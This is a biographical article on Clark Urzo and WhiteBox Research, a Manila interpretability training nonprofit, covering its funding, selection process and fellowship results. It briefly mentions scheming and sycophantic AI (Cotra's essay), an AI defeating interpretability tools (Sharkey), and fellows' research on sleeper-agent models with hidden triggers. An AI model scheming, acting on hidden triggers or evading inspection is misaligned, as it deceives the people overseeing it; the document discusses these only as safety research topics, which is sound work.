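# Clark Urzo, co-founder of WhiteBox Research in Manila

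## Clark Urzo's career before WhiteBox Research

Clark Urzo is a Filipino technology entrepreneur who moved into AI alignment in 2022 and later co-founded WhiteBox Research, a Manila nonprofit that trains people in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of alignment research. WhiteBox Research gives August 2023 as its founding date. By then Urzo had helped build a virtual reality company, won a grant for a programming language and worked briefly as a machine learning engineer for a Californian startup.

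AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its outputs. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it, but programmers didn't choose those numbers, which come from training, and a list of billions of them explains very little by itself. In *A Beautiful Puzzle*, an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, the researcher Thomas Fel says that "glass box" suits these models better than the usual "black box" because people can see everything inside but don't yet know what it means.

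Urzo came to this work partly through effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its national group is EA Philippines. He also came through SERI MATS, as MATS was called in 2022, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors.

Almost all public information about these years comes from Urzo. The fullest account is a biography of a few paragraphs in *1.9 FTE for 9 months to pilot a training program in Manila*, WhiteBox Research's 2023 proposal on Manifund, a website where people publicly pitch projects to donors. People write such biographies to win funding, so outside confirmation matters, and some of the claims have it.

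### Veer and XR Philippines

Urzo's business career began in 2015 with Veer, which Urzo calls one of the first virtual reality companies in the Philippines. (VeeR VR, a video platform, is a different company.) Veer ran marketing events in more than 20 cities that let shoppers try something out, for clients such as the snack brand Jack & Jill and SM Cyberzone, the electronics section of a chain of shopping malls. Its main product was a virtual training programme for airline crews, which Urzo says the Civil Aviation Authority of the Philippines certified.

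A profile of Veer's chief executive, Charles Justin Lim, in the Manila newspaper BusinessWorld helps explain why the young virtual reality company would turn to airlines. Lim, then 22, had first wanted to open a virtual reality arcade, but he found that the public saw the technology as a passing trend and couldn't afford it. A headset cost at least $700 before shipping and needed a gaming computer that cost about ₱50,000 more. Businesses could afford the equipment, and airlines had a particular reason to buy it because the regulator requires them to train their cabin crews. Lim's team planned to simulate a fire on board with panicking passengers, which an airline can't stage in a real cabin. The headset can also record how a trainee responds.

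Lim quoted a price of at most $2,000 per person, against $300,000 for a conventional simulator that takes one trainee. This comparison overstates the headset's advantage if a simulator can train people one after another, because its cost per person would fall below $2,000 after 150 trainees. Still, the sales pitch is close enough to the product described in Urzo's biography to show that Veer was working on crew training. When Lim spoke to the paper, the company was only "about to close a deal" with an airline he declined to name, so the claim that the regulator later certified the product rests on Urzo's word.

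The two accounts of how Veer began aren't quite consistent. Lim said he co-founded a brand called Reality+ in May of the year before the interview, and it later merged with another tech group to form Veer. The article mentions ARKit, augmented reality software that Apple announced in June 2017, so Reality+ can't be older than May 2016, and a Veer formed by the merger can't date from 2015. Urzo most likely belonged to the other group and dates Veer from that group's founding, though neither Urzo nor Lim says so.

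SIGGRAPH's *Cristopher David*, a biography of a speaker at the 2021 computer graphics conference, adds a third name and gives that reading some support. It introduces David as a co-founder of Veer Immersive and the founder of VR Philippines, a community of virtual reality developers that later became XR Philippines ("XR", extended reality, covers both virtual and augmented reality). Urzo was active in the same community and says he was a "key organizer", not a founder. His work included strategy, hackathons with several dozen teams, and publicity that led to interviews on national news and radio. David's biography also mentions regular hackathons and workshops. Since Urzo and David shared a company and a community, they may well have been the "other group" in Lim's story.

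Neither BusinessWorld nor SIGGRAPH mentions Urzo. This is weak evidence that he wasn't a founder, since BusinessWorld was profiling Veer's chief executive and also left out David. Still, there is almost no outside evidence that Urzo co-founded Veer, although outside sources do support the company's existence and its training product. The trade publisher Halldale lists Veer Immersive at an address in Quezon City as a software developer and content studio for virtual and augmented reality, but names no founders.

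### The Pioneer grant and Active Theory

The best-documented event of Urzo's early career is an award from Pioneer, a talent-spotting programme. Its founder, Daniel Gross, introduced it in August 2018 as an attempt to find the world's most brilliant people, wherever they lived, and help them cheaply. The payments company Stripe and the investor Marc Andreessen funded it. Pioneer selected people through an online tournament in which contestants posted regular updates on their projects and gave each other feedback.

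Pioneer's first tournament drew applicants aged 12 to 87 from 100 countries. Pioneer published a list of 17 winners, and Urzo, then 23, was the only one from the Philippines. Urzo's project was a programming language for physics, intended to let anyone who could code contribute to serious research the way volunteers contribute to open-source software, for instance by simulating systems of bodies under gravity. In its short entry on the project, Pioneer did not say how the language would work or how much of it existed.

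Pioneer calls Urzo's "trajectory" "insanely impressive". By its account, Urzo learned to code at 12. By 16 Urzo was doing Laplace transforms (a technique for solving differential equations), tinkering with Arduino circuit boards, reading Marx and Nietzsche and learning conversational German without a teacher, and by 19 Urzo had a virtual reality company. Urzo was 23 in late 2018 and so turned 20 no later than the end of 2015, which agrees with the date Urzo gives for Veer. This is weak evidence for the date, though, because Pioneer probably took these details from Urzo's own application.

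The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted two entries from Pioneer's list, starting with Urzo's, in *Meet the Pioneers* (2018) as examples of how much undiscovered talent there is in the world. The post brought Urzo a much wider readership and shows that Urzo had received the award by December 2018. It doesn't independently confirm the biography, because the blog copied Pioneer's text word for word.

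Urzo calls the award a grant but doesn't say how much money came with it. In October 2018, Pioneer described its standard offer as a $5,000 investment, with the option of a further $100,000 (Pioneer, 2018). If those terms applied, $5,000 is the safest guess.

Pioneer's *Clark Urzo*, a later profile, reports that Urzo moved from the physics language to online education with a project called Blackbelt, which offered "pair learning for new writers and coders". His 2023 biography includes the award and a feature in the online business magazine e27 from the same period, but leaves out both the language and Blackbelt. Probably neither project got very far. Blackbelt is the earliest sign of his interest in how beginners learn technical skills, the problem WhiteBox Research later took on.

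Urzo had one more job in industry before changing fields, working "briefly" on video compression as a machine learning engineer for Active Theory, a startup in California. The biography doesn't date the job or describe its results. It is the only paid machine learning job Urzo mentions, which makes it relevant to what came next, although video compression has little to do with finding out how a network computes its answers.

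### The move to alignment

Urzo traces the interest in alignment to a much older habit of reading "rationalist" writers, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky, Julia Galef and Gwern Branwen. According to the biography, this reading came to more than 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. The rationalists are a loose community of people who try to reason better and correct their own biases, and their main meeting place is the website LessWrong. According to the EA Forum, Yudkowsky founded the site in 2009, starting it off with his earlier posts from a group blog. He was also among the first people to argue at length that a highly capable AI could be catastrophic if its goals were wrong, so a devoted reader would have come across the alignment problem long before it became a common career choice.

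In 2018, the year of the Pioneer award, Urzo also briefly helped run a writing group with the blogger Alexey Guzey. Its members came from r/slatestarcodex, a Reddit forum for readers of Scott Alexander, another early LessWrong contributor. For the next few years, Urzo seems to have been a reader and occasional organiser in this community while working outside it.

The first dated step is a small grant that Urzo received in 2022 "to pivot to technical alignment research". It was a regrant, meaning a grant that an individual makes from a budget provided by a funder. The funder was the philanthropic arm of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, and the grant came through Olivia Jimenez and Akash Wasil. Urzo doesn't state the amount.

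This was an unusual bet for someone in Manila. *Feedback request on EA Philippines career advice research*, a post on the EA Forum, shows that the national group once called AI safety a very pressing problem but declined to recommend it as a career, because it thought a Filipino would need a doctorate before doing technical safety work. This advice was a draft, and the post invited readers to challenge it. Urzo's biography mentions no doctorate and describes a path through a small grant, online workshops and reading groups. Whether that disproves the advice depends on what counts as success. In mid-2023, the WhiteBox Research proposal described Urzo as a part-time independent researcher and listed no alignment papers by Urzo.

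The workshops were part of SERI MATS. The proposal describes Urzo as a virtual participant in the Winter 2022 cohort "under John Wentworth", an independent researcher who works on the theory of how minds and machines divide the world into concepts. Urzo's own paragraph states that Joe Collman, the programme's technical lead, mostly ran the workshops. Urzo doesn't present this online participation as equivalent to a months-long project with a mentor, which would have been a much larger commitment. Collman is also one of Urzo's three references in the proposal, so a donor could have checked the claim with him. The other two are Chris Leong, who founded AI Safety Australia and New Zealand, and Elmer Cuevas, the executive director of EA Philippines.

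Urzo was a facilitator for AGI Safety Fundamentals in the first quarter of 2023, according to Urzo's Manifund profile. The introductory course covers the risks of artificial general intelligence and research into reducing them. Facilitators lead small groups through the readings, which requires a sound grasp of the basics but no research record. The WhiteBox team also told a potential donor, in a reply written mainly by Urzo, that Urzo had taught classes of more than 40 people, but did not say where or in what subject.

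By the summer of 2023 Urzo was also in a reading group on "Key Phenomena in AI Risk". Tushant Jha led it for PIBBSS, which studies AI with ideas from the sciences of living and social systems. Urzo's plans for that September included a "likely" residency in Prague with the organisation Epistea, alongside the first months of WhiteBox, but nothing public shows whether Urzo went.

Urzo came to WhiteBox with a broad education in alignment, some engineering experience and a good record of organising groups. None of this was specialised training in mechanistic interpretability. Wentworth's research is mostly theoretical, AGI Safety Fundamentals is a survey course, and the PIBBSS group read about risk in general. Urzo would therefore have to learn much of the speciality while teaching it.

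Urzo's connection to EA Philippines is thinly documented. In the same proposal, Brian Tan, who had co-founded the group in 2018 and would co-found WhiteBox, counted at least 12 people in it with a strong interest in AI safety and named Urzo as one of them. Twelve is a small number for one of the larger EA groups in a developing country, and two of WhiteBox's three founders, Urzo and Kriz Tahimic, came from those 12. There is no public record of where Urzo went to school or university, or of how Urzo first came across effective altruism.

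In a reply to another Manifund user, Urzo argued that even alignment papers have to start from existing knowledge, and that each branch requires different knowledge and skills. Mechanistic interpretability requires linear algebra, Python programming and some skill at explaining a network without treating it as a person. Singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn, requires algebraic geometry and statistics. Agent foundations, the theory of what it means to pursue goals, requires logic, probability and unusual forms of decision theory. Urzo expected these requirements to grow as the field matured, and feared that new techniques would become hard to learn without a personal mentor in Berkeley, California, where many alignment researchers work. Because researchers' time is valuable, Urzo wanted somebody else to take over the teaching soon.

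## How WhiteBox Research was founded and what Urzo argued for

Urzo co-founded WhiteBox Research to take on some of that teaching. In the summer of 2023, Urzo and two other members of the Philippine effective altruism community, Brian Tan and Kriz Tahimic, asked donors on Manifund to fund a nine-month pilot in Manila. It would train newcomers in only one branch of alignment, mechanistic interpretability. Two Manifund users, Gaurav Yadav and Renan Araujo, posted their doubts below the proposal. Urzo wrote most of the team's answer to Yadav, and it is the clearest public statement of how Urzo thought the organisation should work.

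### The founders

Tan was the organiser. After co-founding EA Philippines, he worked for it full time in 2021 on a grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports EA groups around the world, and then became a CEA contractor helping such groups. He had also spent a year and a half designing user interfaces. He wanted to move into AI safety and was open about how little he knew of it. He had reached the third week of an introductory alignment course and was "slowly" working through the prerequisites for interpretability.

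Tahimic, a fourth-year computer science student on a full scholarship, helped run the EA group at De La Salle University. He was probably the closest of the three to the subject. He was writing a thesis on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and are hard to tell apart. He hoped to reduce the overlap with a penalty that pushes many of the network's values to zero (L1 regularisation) and by training the network on inputs designed to fool it (adversarial training). But he was still doing beginners' exercises, and had just started a tutorial on building a tiny neural network from scratch.

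WhiteBox Research budgeted for 1.9 full-time equivalents (FTE). Urzo would work 0.8 FTE, or four days a week, and lead the training. Tan would work 0.7 FTE on marketing, operations and project management. Tahimic would work 0.4 FTE and share the curriculum work, teaching and mentoring with Urzo.

The team set aside about 70% of its time for finding and training people and 20% for its own studies. This left Urzo less than one paid day a week to learn the speciality the course would teach. He and Tahimic also promised to study outside paid hours and to enter a research competition before their trainees did.

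### The 2023 plan

The course would run for eight weeks in or near a top university in Metro Manila, with 10 to 15 participants. It would combine a flipped classroom, in which students study the material on their own and use class time for exercises, with mastery learning, in which they move on to a new topic only after mastering the last one. The team said it would select for motivation first and ability second, though it planned to recruit from groups already selected for ability, such as mathematics olympiad contestants and pupils of the country's best science schools.

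After the course came a series of milestones:

1. The trainees would win at least third place in an interpretability hackathon run by Alignment Jam, or in an equally credible competition.
2. The best of them would publish three to five posts on a joint research blog, at a standard that researchers in the field would endorse.
3. In a series of research sprints, the group would attack Neel Nanda's list of 200 concrete open problems. It aimed for a decisive solution to at least one, then a steady flow of write-ups.
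4. By the end of the nine months, at least three people besides the founders would be able to do serious interpretability research.

Outsiders would judge the first two, which makes them better targets than attendance or satisfaction scores. The fourth was looser, since it could be met either by a place as a MATS research fellow in 2024 or by reaching "a certain bar of research quality", which the proposal didn't define. The team also defined failure in advance as fewer than 10 reasonably talented people joining, or no more than five finishing.

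This was a lot to expect from beginners, even talented ones, and from teachers who were partly beginners themselves. Nanda, a founding figure of the field, notes in the introduction to the list that doctoral programmes take several years to teach people to do research.

### The concrete open problems

Nanda (2022) wrote *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* mainly for newcomers to the subject who wanted somewhere to start. He graded the problems by difficulty, guessing that someone with the basic skills could finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks but would need at least several weeks for a B problem. A C problem could take an intern two or three months, and a D problem was only a rough idea that needed planning before anyone could begin.

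One problem is to work out, from a very small network's internal values, how it adds five-digit numbers and whether its method resembles the roundabout, wave-based one that another network had learned for a related kind of arithmetic. Another problem concerns GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. When researchers delete a component that matters for one grammatical task, a later component compensates. Deleting a component is therefore a worse test of what it does than one would expect, and Nanda asks whether the model has other backups of this kind.

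Nanda chose problems he thought beginners could most easily make progress on, and he warned that this left out many important but vaguer ones. WhiteBox accepted that its trainees wouldn't be working on the most important questions in the field. It wanted to use the problems to measure whether the group could produce research that others could build on. Tan set a lower standard in a 2024 update. He called the problems "excellent forcing functions" for learning the fundamentals and said the team didn't expect immediately useful research from its fellows.

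The list soon became outdated, and in July 2024 Nanda added a note that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. It didn't cover sparse autoencoders, for example, a newer tool for separating the features that superposition mixes together. This weakens the original plan more than Tan's later version, since an outdated problem can still be good practice.

### The first grants

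WhiteBox asked for $73,460 to cover the founders' pay and running costs for nine months. It said it could run a smaller version for $34,700, with the equivalent of 1.8 full-time staff for six months. The full budget is roughly $4,900 to $7,300 per trainee, or about $24,500 for each of the three researchers it hoped to produce.

The first large contribution was a regrant of $12,000 from Araujo, who had spent a year and a half searching for talent in Brazil through the Condor Camp programme. Araujo hoped that others would add at least $23,000, which would have brought the project to its minimum, but the transactions on Tan's Manifund profile show only four more gifts worth $420 in all, for a total of $12,420. Urzo had set up a prediction market for people to bet on whether the team would reach a target of about $37,000. When Austin Chen approved the project for Manifund, he praised the idea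 but credited it to Tahimic, and Tan later corrected him.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future, saved the full plan in November 2023 with a grant of $61,460. This equals the $73,460 WhiteBox had asked for minus Araujo's $12,000, so the fund seems to have covered the rest of the preferred budget. With the small gifts, the two sources gave $73,880, though WhiteBox puts the total at $72,490 in its 2024 proposal and doesn't explain the difference. The Manifund money paid the three founders from about the start of December to early January and covered an assistant's salary for February and some running costs.

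Araujo and Yadav both put much of their confidence in Tan. Yadav had seen Tan's work with EA groups and expected him to carry out his plans. Araujo had spoken to Tan months earlier and thought him organised and competent, but admitted knowing less about the other two founders. Neither praised or criticised Urzo individually. In the public discussion, Urzo mainly argued for the programme.

### Why Manila

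The proposal argued that foreign researchers could make their grants last much longer by moving to Manila, where a furnished one-bedroom flat cost $250 to $400 a month, people spoke English and the visa rules were lax. It also argued that people from Southeast Asia could learn the subject there without first finding the money to move to London or Berkeley.

Yadav thought another hub might be useful but wondered whether people interested in alignment would gain more from visiting Berkeley. Urzo agreed that a visit was worthwhile for anyone with the means. But Urzo argued that many potential researchers in the region would find the trip expensive or difficult, especially when funding was scarce, and that alignment needed hubs in more parts of the world.

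This is a good answer for local people. If they can't get to Berkeley, their choice is between a course in Manila and teaching themselves. However, Urzo gave no figures for how many people were in this position. The answer is much weaker for foreigners, who would be leaving their mentors and colleagues to save on rent.

Araujo had a more modest reason for backing the idea. Funders had tried so few programmes outside the main hubs that they would learn something from this one whether or not it succeeded, and visa rules kept a lot of talented people out of those hubs. Araujo accepted that existing hubs might well be a more cost-effective place to spend the money, and that WhiteBox might not find enough talented people. But the argument can justify a $12,000 experiment without proof that Manila is better than Berkeley.

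Urzo's views on prerequisites complicate the case for a regional hub. Wanting to spare senior researchers from teaching is a reason to have specialised teachers soon. But if Urzo was right that new techniques might require a personal mentor in Berkeley, a school in Manila would struggle to teach them unless its teachers had first learned them from such a mentor.

### One narrow subject

Most programmes for beginners covered alignment broadly. WhiteBox named BlueDot Impact's AI Safety Fundamentals course and ML4Good, a programme run by the French group EffiSciences, as examples. It knew of only one earlier attempt to build a whole group around interpretability, which was REMIX, run by the alignment organisation Redwood Research. By teaching one subject in depth, the founders hoped to develop a process that others could repeat, and to beat larger programmes on quality and cost.

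They chose interpretability for its "tight feedback loops". A student can guess how a small network works, change something inside it and see fairly quickly whether the result fits the guess. Someone working on the theory of goals may wait months to learn whether an idea is any good. Small models also need little computing power, which matters to a group with little money. Nanda recommended the field to beginners for similar reasons, and Araujo thought it had a good record of drawing people into AI safety and giving them useful skills.

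WhiteBox also called the concrete open problems "highly neglected" and cited a spreadsheet as evidence, probably the public one Jay Bailey had made so people could sign up for problems from Nanda's list. Yadav was 60% sure that interpretability was, if anything, slightly saturated. The two claims are compatible, because WhiteBox was talking about particular problems and Yadav about the whole field. However, a sign-up sheet is poor evidence of neglect, since people can work on a problem without signing up. Urzo's reply didn't address the point.

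Yadav was right that the field was crowded. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said it had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Beginners therefore have more people to learn from but also more competition for the easy problems.

Interpretability researchers have changed their view of the field's problems a great deal since 2023. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists unsolved problems in the methods, in their practical uses and in how the research fits into society and policy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team has given up ambitious reverse engineering in favour of work that directly helps to make AI safe. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar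 shift at Anthropic, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Callum McDougall, who co-wrote the DeepMind piece, had agreed to advise WhiteBox in 2023 and had co-founded ARENA, a training programme for alignment engineers. A change like this was bound to hurt a course built around one list of problems. The skills it taught probably stayed useful for longer, because people still need to run careful experiments on a network's internals, whether they want to explain it completely or just detect misbehaviour.

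### Speed

Yadav also doubted the plan to tackle the problems in sprints. Yadav wrote that sprints might suit small tasks, but that rushing is probably a bad way to learn. Yadav was only 45% sure of this and had written the comment quickly.

Urzo replied that there are different kinds of speed. Urzo wanted a high "rate of exploration", meaning that students should reduce their biggest uncertainties about a topic as quickly as they could. "Moving around produces information," Urzo wrote, and students should run into mistakes and dead ends early because these show where the topic's boundaries lie. Urzo saw no sense in writing papers as fast as possible, or in grinding through research questions like the practice puzzles that programmers solve before job interviews.

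A student would take an open question, try to split it into two dozen smaller ones, each answerable in one sitting, and see how many they could answer in a given time. For the network that adds five-digit numbers, they might spend one sitting finding out whether it learns each digit separately and another on how it carries a one. Urzo wanted students to think this way while coding in a Jupyter notebook, a document that lets people run a few lines of code at a time and see the results immediately. With practice, they would get from question to result faster, until the process became second nature.

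This answers much of Yadav's objection. A student who tests 10 small guesses in a day will usually learn more about a network than one who spends the day polishing a single guess, and the method suits a subject in which experiments are quick to run. It works less well for the harder problems on Nanda's list, where much of the work is finding the right smaller questions. Beginners can also misread their results. An experiment may fail because the idea was wrong or because the code was, and a student who can't tell which learns very little from the failure. Fast exploration therefore needs someone experienced to look over the results.

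### The shortage of mentors

WhiteBox was short of experienced mentors. Yadav counted only one founder with any formal mentorship or experience in interpretability and thought this founder would struggle to guide 10 to 15 trainees. Araujo expected finding experienced mentors to be the main challenge.

Urzo conceded part of this. The team expected to manage the training phase by itself but would probably need help with the research phase, so it planned to find a research adviser. Urzo and Tahimic would do most of the student advising, with guidance from the adviser, until the team had learned or hired enough to no longer need one. The flipped classroom would also save time, because the founders would prepare the materials only once and could then concentrate on the exercises.

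Urzo's experience of teaching large classes is relevant to the eight-week course, where the exercises have known answers. It is weak evidence of whether someone can supervise research, where nobody knows the answer and the supervisor's main job is to spot a bad question or a false result early. Relaying an adviser's advice through Urzo and Tahimic would also be slow, whereas Urzo wanted quick exploration. The team had emailed Nanda and Joseph Bloom, another interpretability researcher, but Nanda hadn't replied when Araujo made the grant. McDougall was the only outside expert who had agreed to help.

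Araujo funded the project anyway. The founders were junior, but no other group seemed to be trying to fill the gap in Southeast Asia. The founders might also become the experienced people the region lacked by running the programme. On this view, part of the money was for training Urzo, Tan and Tahimic.

### The policy on capabilities work

Araujo also worried that interpretability is "quite dual-use". Someone who understands how a network works may be able to make it safer or more capable, and the first programme of its kind in the region could end up producing people who make networks more capable. Araujo didn't think this risk was large, because the team was aware of it and AI was already so popular that one small course would hardly add to the excitement.

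In its proposal, WhiteBox Research said it would refuse support to anyone who wanted a non-safety job at a top AI lab or wanted to do explicit capabilities research, meaning work intended to make AI systems more powerful. It was also drafting rules on sharing potentially dangerous findings, and would expel people who repeatedly broke them. Otherwise the founders preferred persuasion to control. They thought that open discussion would lead to sounder beliefs than pressure from above, and that the kind of person who would do well in alignment would eventually accept the arguments for safety.

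By 2024 WhiteBox Research had reworded the policy to exclude any role or project it considered harmful, such as capabilities research and capabilities jobs at top labs. The new wording gave the team more discretion and no longer ruled out every non-safety job at those labs. Either version could keep WhiteBox from helping someone into such work, but graduates could still take their skills there later. The founders were relying on choosing the right people and persuading them to prevent that.

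## The fellowship in Manila and Urzo's role in it

By early 2024 the founders had named the programme the WhiteBox AI Interpretability Fellowship and made it much longer than the eight-week course they had first planned. WhiteBox calls it a five-month programme, but the first cohort took just over six months, including a three-week break in the middle. It was free, part-time and in person. Fellows spent 10 to 15 hours a week on it, mostly in one eight-hour session on Saturdays, and those who finished received ₱10,000 (about $178). The founders put a lot of work into choosing fellows.

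### Choosing the fellows

The team spent about a month on publicity. Around 27 people came to an online discussion about planning a career in the age of AI, and four of them later won places. In total, 53 people applied and 13 got in, slightly above the targets of 50 and 12.

Tan described the three-stage selection in a March 2024 update. The first stage used Bongard problems, visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out what property one set of pictures shares and a second set lacks. This is a bit like interpretability, where a researcher may compare the inputs that activate part of a network with those that don't and guess what the part is for.

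The first stage also had essay questions on two pieces of alignment writing. In one, Ajeya Cotra asks whether training would produce an AI that wants to help (a saint), one that only wants approval (a sycophant) or one that cooperates only to further its own goals (a schemer). In the other, Lee Sharkey considers how an AI might defeat the tools researchers use to look inside it. Applicants had to think about the case for safety before any teaching began. This suited the team, which hoped to persuade its graduates to stay out of capabilities work.

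Next came coding problems that were hard to solve even with GPT-4, which was then one of OpenAI's best models. The last stage was an unstructured interview modelled on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast. Cowen co-writes Marginal Revolution, the blog that had reprinted Urzo's Pioneer entry in 2018. This format can reveal an unusual mind, but it also gives the interviewer's taste a lot of influence because applicants don't all answer the same questions.

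The fellows were 18 to 26 years old, with an average age of 21. They included a silver medallist from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a 19-year-old with seed funding for a startup, and a fluent speaker of Lojban, an invented language based on formal logic. Araujo had worried that WhiteBox wouldn't find enough talented people, but it seems to have found enough for the first cohort.

The team preferred potential to experience, and some of the people it rejected knew more about machine learning than those it accepted. Tan thought the course would therefore probably have to cover more of the basics than ARENA did, and that the fellows might not get far into interpretability until the research phase in June. WhiteBox had cited its narrow focus when asking donors for money, so teaching more of the basics was a real departure from the plan. For the first few months, the fellowship was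 probably closer to a general machine learning course than the 2023 proposal suggests.

### The Trials

The training phase, called the Trials, ran from 24 February to 11 May and included a two-night retreat. Fellows submitted exercises and received feedback through GitHub Classroom and nbgrader, tools for distributing and marking coding assignments. The team later decided to automate more of the checking so fellows would get answers sooner. This fits Urzo's argument that students should shorten the time between a question and its result.

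Towards the end, the fellows held a two-day hackathon of their own, where they learned TransformerLens, a software library for examining the insides of language models, and tried research in groups. The winners repeated an earlier project, *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, about a neuron that helps determine when the model writes "an". They then used the same methods to look for the parts that determine whether it writes "has" or "have", and called their report *We has an neuron*. Repeating a known result and then extending it to a similar question is a good first exercise, because the student can see from the original what success should look like.

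WhiteBox Research reports that participants gave an average of 9.5 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend the Trials. Only 10 of the 13 answered, and the other three may well have been less happy. If each of them had given a 5, the average would have been about 8.5, which is still good and roughly the minimum the team set itself for both cohorts.

WhiteBox also gives a net promoter score of +89. This is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less, so 10 answers can only produce multiples of 10. A score of +89 would fit nine answers, eight of them a 9 or a 10. The error is too small to change the overall conclusion.

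The average participant's interest in becoming an interpretability or safety researcher rose from "neutral" to "interested", which on WhiteBox's scale meant it was one of their top three career plans. That is encouraging, but people often report more interest in a subject just after spending 11 weeks on it with teachers they like. What the participants did a year later would be much better evidence.

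### Two hackathons

In May 2024, fellows from the first cohort did well in two short research competitions run by Apart Research, which helps promising entrants continue their work. These are the cohort's most credible results because outsiders judged them.

A team of three won first place and $1,000 at the AI and Democracy Hackathon on 3–6 May. Its project, *Beyond Refusal*, was about removing hazards from open-source models. *Results from the AI x Democracy Research Sprint* (2024), the organisers' own account, lists the project among four winners and mentions 19 other entries. Only one member, Ivan Enclonar, was a fellow. Kyle Reynoso worked for WhiteBox, and Lexley Villasis was neither a fellow nor on the staff, so the prize is as much evidence of WhiteBox's hiring as of its teaching.

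The other result is better evidence for the training. Four fellows won third place and $300 at the AI Security Evaluation Hackathon on 25–27 May, two weeks after the Trials ended. Advised by Reynoso, they built a test of how well models refuse to answer dangerous questions.

With this result, the team can fairly claim to have met the first milestone in its 2023 plan. But neither contest was about interpretability, and the third-place project tested models without examining their internals. The fellows showed that they could do quick, useful safety work, which isn't quite the skill the programme was set up to teach.

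### The Proving Ground

Ten of the 13 went on to the Proving Ground, the guided research phase, which ran from 1 June to 31 August. That was well above the failure threshold the team had set in 2023.

Six fellows each worked alone on one of Nanda's concrete open problems. Two became interns on an Apart Research project that tested whether AI could contribute to catastrophic cyberattacks. The last two studied "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a hidden trigger makes them act harmfully, and used sparse autoencoders to look for ways to understand and weaken this behaviour. Their work was closest to where the field was going. Nanda stopped recommending his list of problems that July, when the six fellows using it were already halfway through their projects.

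WhiteBox found outside mentors for most fellows, though it had first planned for the founders to do most of the advising. Three AI safety researchers, Maheep Chaudhary, Clement Neo and Jonathan Ng, agreed to be mentors. Lee Sharkey, whose essay the applicants had read, joined Callum McDougall as an adviser to the organisation.

This partly answered Yadav's and Araujo's worries about mentoring, though it didn't provide many hours of it. When WhiteBox Research was looking for mentors in April, it asked them for one video call of about 45 minutes a week with one or two fellows, which comes to less than 10 hours over 13 weeks. Someone with a bug in an experiment could lose most of a week before an expert saw it, so the fellows still depended heavily on Urzo and Reynoso between calls.

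### The team's forecasts

In July 2024 WhiteBox published the odds it gave itself of meeting three goals by the end of the year. Three people, presumably Urzo, Tan and Reynoso, each wrote down a probability for each goal, and the team took the plain average:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃) / 3

Guesses of 40%, 50% and 72%, for example, would average to 54%. This method, called linear opinion pooling with equal weights, evens out individual quirks. It can't remove any optimism the three people share, which is a risk because they all worked for the programme they were judging.

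The team also set harder goals for January to May 2025 and estimated its chance of meeting each one if it had met the matching goal for 2024. The last column shows the rough chance of meeting both, found by multiplying the two figures.

| Goal | 2024 target and forecast | 2025 target and forecast, if 2024 is met | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve or make substantial progress on concrete open problems | 4 problems by September: 54% | 8 more: 55% | 30% |
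| Fellows win a research fellowship, job or grant in AI safety, at least half-time | 1 fellow: 75% | 2 more: 65% | 49% |
| Fellows spend at least 10 hours a week on alignment study or interpretability projects | 4 fellows: 79% | 4 more: 89% | 70% |

The first goal has the clearest standard, because "substantial progress" meant a paper, post or demonstration at least as rigorous as *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*. With six fellows on one problem each, 54% is about the chance of meeting the goal if each fellow has an independent 60% chance of success. That 60% seems optimistic for people who had started the course in February, and the team gave the small number of fellows and the short time as its main reasons for doubt.

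WhiteBox made the second goal easier. In April it wanted a fellow to enter a full-time research programme such as MATS. By July a half-time place, a job or a grant was enough. The team raised its forecast from 52% to 75% after Apart Research invited all five fellows from the two hackathon teams to join its lab, probably in October or November. The place also had to be "counterfactual", meaning that the fellow wouldn't have got it without WhiteBox. This is the right thing to measure, but it is very hard to check, especially for people who were winning international competitions before they applied.

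To meet the third goal, fellows only had to keep going, because the fellowship already took up at least 10 hours a week.

The team opened prediction markets on all three goals so that outsiders could bet against it. It made every forecast conditional on WhiteBox receiving full funding for its second cohort. WhiteBox got enough for only the smaller of its two budgets, so a strict reader could argue that the forecasts never applied. Tan's 2025 final reports to Manifund account for the money and leave the first cohort's results to a separate retrospective.

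### The second cohort

WhiteBox nearly ran out of money between cohorts. It wanted $136,240 to employ the equivalent of 3.75 full-time staff for nine months, or at least $86,400 for 2.75 staff over eight months. Meta Charity Funders, a group of donors, rejected its application. Fourteen gifts through Manifund brought in $2,005, which paid part of the September salaries. Two weeks before the first cohort ended, the team still had no funding for another.

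The Long-Term Future Fund gave the team another grant, of $93,200, in September 2024. The team had planned a second cohort from about October to March 2025. It wanted at least 12 people to complete the Trials and 10 to complete the research phase, or about $9,300 for each person expected to finish. It had also rented an office until May 2025 where former fellows could keep working.

When Tan filed the final reports, the second cohort was under way. The team planned to start another round in June 2025, open to anyone in Southeast Asia, perhaps with a full-time bootcamp of two to four weeks in Manila. It was also considering teaching some fellows to do evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, because demand for them was high.

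Two pages suggest that WhiteBox reached beyond the Philippines. AI Safety Diliman's *Intro to AI Safety Talk*, an event page from 2026, introduces Reynoso as a former Learning Director of WhiteBox who mentored fellows "in the Philippines and across APAC", the Asia-Pacific region. On a donation page that was online by August 2025, WhiteBox Research says it aims to develop researchers "in Asia", where it used to write "Southeast Asia". Neither page confirms that the planned regional round took place. Reynoso could have mentored people abroad by video, and WhiteBox could have changed its stated aim without running the round.

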